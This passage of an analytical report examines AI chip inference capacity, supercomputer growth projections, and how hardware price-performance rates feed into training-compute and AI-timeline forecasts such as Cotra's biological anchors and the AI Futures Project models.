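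Large models do not fit on one chip, so communication between chips is a further limit. Golden and colleagues calculate that a typical model with 70 billion weights needs between 2 and 576 accelerators, depending on how much memory each has. Chips that share a model must constantly exchange results. In their analysis, Groq's accelerator is among the best options for decode if communication takes no time, but not under realistic delays.

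These delays also limit the benefit of faster memory. Epoch AI modelled the economics of running language models and found that the speed at which operators can serve a model rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth would make generation about 26% faster.

### An index for running models

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index on 9 November 2026. Inference means running a trained model. The index estimates how much of a fixed workload a chip can handle, given its arithmetic speed, memory and communication with other chips. It expresses the result as a number of GB300s.

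Epoch AI had taken a similar approach in *Is a compute crunch coming*. It modelled the time needed for prefill and decode and allowed for two common software techniques. One splits long prompts into chunks, and the other guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together. Epoch AI then calibrated the model against real-world measurements collected by SemiAnalysis. It estimated that the chips in the study could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, depending on the length of the requests. Because the workload alone can change the estimate 40-fold, an index has to hold the workload fixed.

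On the agent workloads that Epoch AI modelled, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high, according to Nexithon Technologies. At the prices in Epoch AI's 2026 sales study, a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100, so it would deliver roughly 15 times as much agent capacity per dollar, compared with 2.33 times as much TPP per dollar. For this kind of work, the price-performance trends greatly understate what buyers gained from the new generation.

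Communication between chips explains part of the gain. Nvidia sells the same silicon in servers that link eight GPUs and in racks that link 72. In the index, each GPU in a 72-GPU rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of one in an eight-GPU server.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with Epoch AI's data on chip sales. Capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have better memory and faster links, so each unit of 8-bit computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

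The hardware database or its 2023 predecessor has fields for most of what the index needs: peak speed, memory size, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth of links between chips. In 2023, link bandwidth was available for 45 of the 47 chips. But the number of chips linked in one group is a property of the server or rack, so two database entries can be nearly identical despite the 1.9-fold difference that number makes.

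The index is still a model that starts from rated specifications. Its results hold for the workloads Epoch AI chose and the serving software it assumed, both of which can matter as much as the chip. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran coding agents on one server with eight B300 GPUs. Adding shared storage for earlier context raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold on the same hardware. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an interest in the result, but the mechanism is plausible. Without the storage, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier computation.

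Measured gains on agent workloads also far exceed the rise in peak speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 supported 57.5 simultaneous agents in the AgentPerf benchmark and an H200 supported 1.4, a 41-fold difference. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the index suggests a ratio below 25. Differences in models, response-time targets or software tuning could explain the higher ratio.

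The GB300 system supported 61,400 agents per megawatt, 24 times as many as the H200 system's 2,600. Together, the two sets of figures imply that power per GPU rose about 1.7-fold, in which case peak 8-bit speed per watt rose only about 1.4-fold.

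## How the trends enter forecasts of computing power and AI timelines

Forecasters rarely model memory or the links between chips. Most start from peak performance and cover everything else with one factor, the share of peak that a training run achieves. Their forecasts of training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, rest on an identity:

training compute = spending on chip time × peak FLOP per dollar × share of peak achieved.

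For example, an A100 running at 40% of peak for two years delivers about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar of its purchase price, so $100 million of A100 time yields about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The yearly growth factor for training compute is the factor for training cost multiplied by the factor for compute per dollar. Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5-fold a year and training cost 3.5-fold. That leaves a factor of 5 / 3.5 ≈ 1.43, or growth of about 43% a year, for hardware and utilisation together, which falls between the 30% and 49% a year that researchers have measured for price-performance.

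This agreement is a consistency check and does not prove either rate. If the 5 represents any value between 4.5 and 5.5, the remainder could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.6, a range that includes both rates. The inputs are also not independent. Developers seldom publish what a training run cost, so analysts usually estimate it from the number of chips, the hours and the price of a chip, which means the 3.5 already depends on hardware prices. The remainder also combines the hardware trend with changes in utilisation and number format, so a fall in one could hide a rise in another.

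The share of peak cannot grow for long. It usually lies between 20% and 70%, so even a move from the bottom of that range to the top would increase training compute only 3.5-fold, less than one year's growth. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects it to reach nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027. In the identity, longer runs count as more spending on chip time. If run length stopped growing and developers did not buy chips any faster, growth in training compute would drop from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

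### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known AI forecast built on this identity is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra then projected when a developer could afford that much computation, given cheaper hardware, rising spending and better algorithms. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the report's median date as 2050. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has a similar structure and lets users adjust investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and the compute required.

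For hardware, Cotra assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years around 2025. Cotra thought this was faster than recent progress, estimating a doubling time of three to four years for 2008 to 2018. Two years after Cotra's forecast, *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of 2.46 years for 2006 to 2021, which supported Cotra's assumption, though only for 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs in general.

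Cotra's forecast was further off on spending than on hardware. It assumed that from 2025 the cost of the largest training run would double every two years, or grow 1.41-fold a year, but Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the ratio of spending to Cotra's forecast grows 2.5-fold each year. If hardware improves by 49% a year instead of Cotra's 32%, the corresponding ratio for hardware grows only 1.13-fold each year.

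Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that Cotra and Tom Davidson both underestimated growth in effective compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software. Davidson's model, which came after Cotra's and built on the same method, originally dated artificial general intelligence to 2040. With updated compute and algorithm trends, its median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

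### The 2030 supercomputer

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used the hardware data more directly in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They collected public information on 501 systems from 2019 to 2025 and combined it with Epoch AI's chip data to estimate each system's performance, cost and power. A wrong price or power rating for one popular chip therefore affects the estimates for many systems. They then fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when first operational.

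Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, which implies that performance per dollar grew 2.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.32-fold, close to the rate for Nvidia's flagship chips. Extending the trends to June 2030 gives the projections below. The last column shows how fast the record for a single data centre has grown since mid-2024, based on Epoch AI's series on computing capacity and its *AI data centers*.

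| | Leading system, March 2025 | Growth per year, 2019–2025 | Projection for June 2030 | Growth of the record since mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | 1.6-fold | 2 million | – |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9-fold | $200 billion | – |
| Power | 300 MW | 2.0-fold | 9 GW | 2.3-fold |
| Performance | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 2.5-fold | 2 × 10²² FLOP/s | 3.3-fold |

The power figures are slightly inconsistent. Doubling every year from 300 MW would give over 11 GW by June 2030. Elsewhere Pilz and colleagues give a doubling time of 13 months, or 1.9-fold growth a year, which leads to about 9 GW. The 1.9-fold rate also agrees better with their finding that performance per watt grew 1.34-fold a year, since dividing 2.5-fold annual performance growth by 1.9 gives about 1.32.

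Computing capacity has so far grown faster than projected. Extending the trend from March 2025 gives the leading system about 0.9 million H100-equivalents (the capacity of that many Nvidia H100s) in November 2026. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million. The largest sites' power capacity is approaching a gigawatt, close to the trend's projection of about 0.9 GW. The comparison is approximate, because a site can hold more than one system and the capacity estimates may not use 16-bit speeds throughout.

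Growth would be slower under announced plans. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would mean that capacity had doubled every 11 months since Colossus 2. That would still exceed the projection, which implies about 2.7 million by then. Pilz and colleagues expected electrical power to be the main constraint, since 9 GW is the output of nine nuclear reactors and exceeds the demand of any existing industrial site. Funding seems less likely to be the limit. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capital spending Epoch AI tracks came to $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

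### The AI Futures Project's models

Hardware efficiency is an explicit input to the AI Futures Project's compute forecast, but it plays little part in the group's current AI timelines. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the group's *AI 2027* scenario, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The stock would grow about 2.25-fold a year, which Dean attributes to factors of 1.35 from chip efficiency and 1.65 from chip production.

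Efficiency here means performance per unit of chip area. Dean expected the leading chip's 16-bit speed to rise sixfold over three years, from the H100 to Nvidia's Rubin generation, and its area to rise 2.4-fold. Efficiency would therefore rise 2.5-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year.

Dean credits the 1.35 figure to Epoch AI's historical trend but doesn't say which one. The closest published rate is Rahman's 36% a year, which describes the speed of whole chips and so includes growth in their area. If that is the source, Dean may be counting growth in area twice, because Dean measures production by total chip area. The Rubin example supports the same rate but was a projection.

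Changing the efficiency rate by ten percentage points in either direction would move the forecast stock at the end of 2027 to roughly 80 million or 120 million. The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Dean predicted that annual production would grow 2.2- to 2.3-fold a year from 2024 to 2026, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

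Dean's cost estimates also assume that the total cost of owning one H100-equivalent falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, which amounts to a 35% yearly gain in computation per dollar.

The group's timelines model of December 2025 takes the leading developer's compute over time as an input and multiplies it by software efficiency to get effective compute. It then estimates how much effective compute would fully automate coding. This estimate uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In most of the model's simulations, most progress comes from software. The model omits the possibility that AI will speed up chip design.

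Compute growth still affects the forecast dates. When the group lowered its projections for the leading developer's compute and human workforce, its forecast for a superhuman coder became about a year later. The compute projection depends on chip prices, but also on investment, chip production and energy.

The 2026 updates rely even less on hardware. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its simplest uplift model has three inputs, none of which concerns chips. With Kokotajlo's values, uplift starts at 2, its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and coding is fully automated when uplift reaches 20, which the model projects for May 2028.

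In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Their simple models extrapolate AI's research ability, its uplift and the share of research tasks it automates. They also rerun the full timelines model, which includes the compute series, and keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate.

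The rate of hardware improvement could hardly matter over such a short period. In one year, growth of 49% gives 15% more computation per dollar than growth of 30%, which is equal to one month of growth in training compute.

### Separating algorithms from hardware

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) remove the effect of the hardware trend from the fall in AI prices. They collected the prices of running AI models on standard tests from April 2024 to November 2025. For leading models on tests of science knowledge and mathematics, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Cheaper hardware, better algorithms and thinner profit margins could all have contributed.

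To limit the effect of margins, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can run, so competition should keep prices close to cost. They then divided the price decline by a hardware rate from Rahman (2024) and attributed the remaining factor, about 3 a year, to algorithms:

algorithmic gain = fall in open-model prices ÷ gain in hardware price-performance.

Any error in the hardware rate therefore passes straight into the result, in the opposite direction. If the rate was the 30% a year for Nvidia's flagships, open-model prices must have fallen about 3 × 1.30 = 3.9-fold a year. Other rates would divide the same decline differently:

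| Hardware gain per year | Basis | Algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30-fold | Nvidia flagships | 3.0-fold |
| 1.49-fold | Chips sold, fitted over 2023–2025 | 2.6-fold |
| 1.78-fold | Chips sold, second quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.2-fold |

The last row covers almost the same months as the price data, when buyers were switching to Blackwell chips. That row probably overcorrects, because companies also serve models on chips they bought earlier. Using peak performance causes an error in the other direction, because newer chips run language models better than their rated speeds imply, and that improvement is counted as algorithmic. Algorithms remain the larger factor in every row, but the "3" could easily be nearer 2.

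### How much the hardware rate changes a forecast

Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies computation per dollar by 3.7, while growth of 49% multiplies it by 7.3, about twice as much. Training compute now grows 5-fold a year, which means it doubles in about five months. A forecaster who picked the wrong rate would therefore be off by about five months after five years.

The rate matters far more if spending slows. The table shows how long a tenfold rise in training compute would take, with the share of peak held constant:

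| Growth in spending | Hardware at 30% a year | Hardware at 49% a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold a year (today's pace) | 1.5 years | 1.4 years | 1.5 months |
| Doubling every two years (Cotra's assumption) | 3.8 years | 3.1 years | 8 months |
| None | 8.8 years | 5.8 years | 3 years |

Spending cannot keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $525 billion in five years, well above Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP. Growth in new computing capacity has already slowed from about 6-fold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the Rubin generation of chips. Demand, however, favors continued growth. Bogaart and colleagues report that demand for AI-generated text is growing about 10-fold a year, while supply is growing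 3- to 4-fold.

A slowdown in compute growth would also affect forecasts that don't use chip data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) observes that AI's time horizon and developers' total research compute have both grown at constant rates. If compute growth drives the time horizon, extrapolating the time horizon alone implicitly assumes that compute will keep growing at the same rate. In the paper's model, slower compute growth delays long time horizons and high reliability the most.

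### Physical limits

The argument that hardware progress will slow is mainly that transistors can shrink only so far. In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found from data on 1,948 GPUs that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all of the gains in speed. They assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and thought the limit was most likely between that size and 3 nanometres. After that, designers could still add cores by using fewer transistors in each one, until they could reduce that number no further. The median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. Speed would level off between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

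The H100, at roughly 6.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, was already close to the lower end. But the forecast leaves out chips stacked in three dimensions and tensor cores, which make the H100 about 15 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. It also doesn't predict prices. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that prices would stay constant when they estimated computation per dollar at the limit. In the comments on *Predicting GPU Performance*, one of them wrote that they had wanted to forecast computation per dollar but found price developments too hard to estimate. Competition or cheaper manufacturing could keep lowering the cost of computation after speed levels off.

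Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that Nvidia began joining several dies, the separate pieces of silicon that make up a chip, with Blackwell because single dies were nearing the largest area that manufacturing equipment can pattern. Joining dies makes each chip faster, but the buyer also pays for more silicon. Dean's figures imply that the B200 has 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit speed on about twice the area, so speed per unit of area rose only 1.25-fold in about two years. On that measure, progress between the two generations was already well below the 1.35-fold a year that Dean assumed.

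Energy sets a more distant limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, studied the transistor technology behind today's chips. They added the energy that transistors use when they switch to the energy needed to move data along the wires:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches per FLOP) + (wire capacitance × voltage²).

Ho and colleagues simulated the plausible range of each quantity and got a central estimate of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10¹², so there are even odds that efficiency will stop improving before it reaches about 200 times the H100's level. If efficiency improves by 30% to 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take 16 to 20 years from the H100's release in 2022. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, and a limit five times lower would be reached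 11 to 14 years after that release. Ho and colleagues add that energy is only a small part of the cost of computation, so this limit would constrain the size of data centres before it had much effect on prices.

Gains from smaller number formats are the closest to running out. Going from 16 bits to 4 meant halving the format twice, and halving it twice more would leave a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues find it implausible that such gains could continue. They criticise "Huang's law", the rapid rate of GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, for counting the move from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic as ordinary progress, which nearly doubles the apparent rate.

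Sales data do not yet show a slowdown, since the 49% annual rate comes from 2023 to 2025. But that rate reflects only one change of generation, and part of it depends on 4-bit arithmetic. For Rubin to gain from halving the format again, it would have to use 2-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin but had recorded no sales of it by the end of its July quarter.
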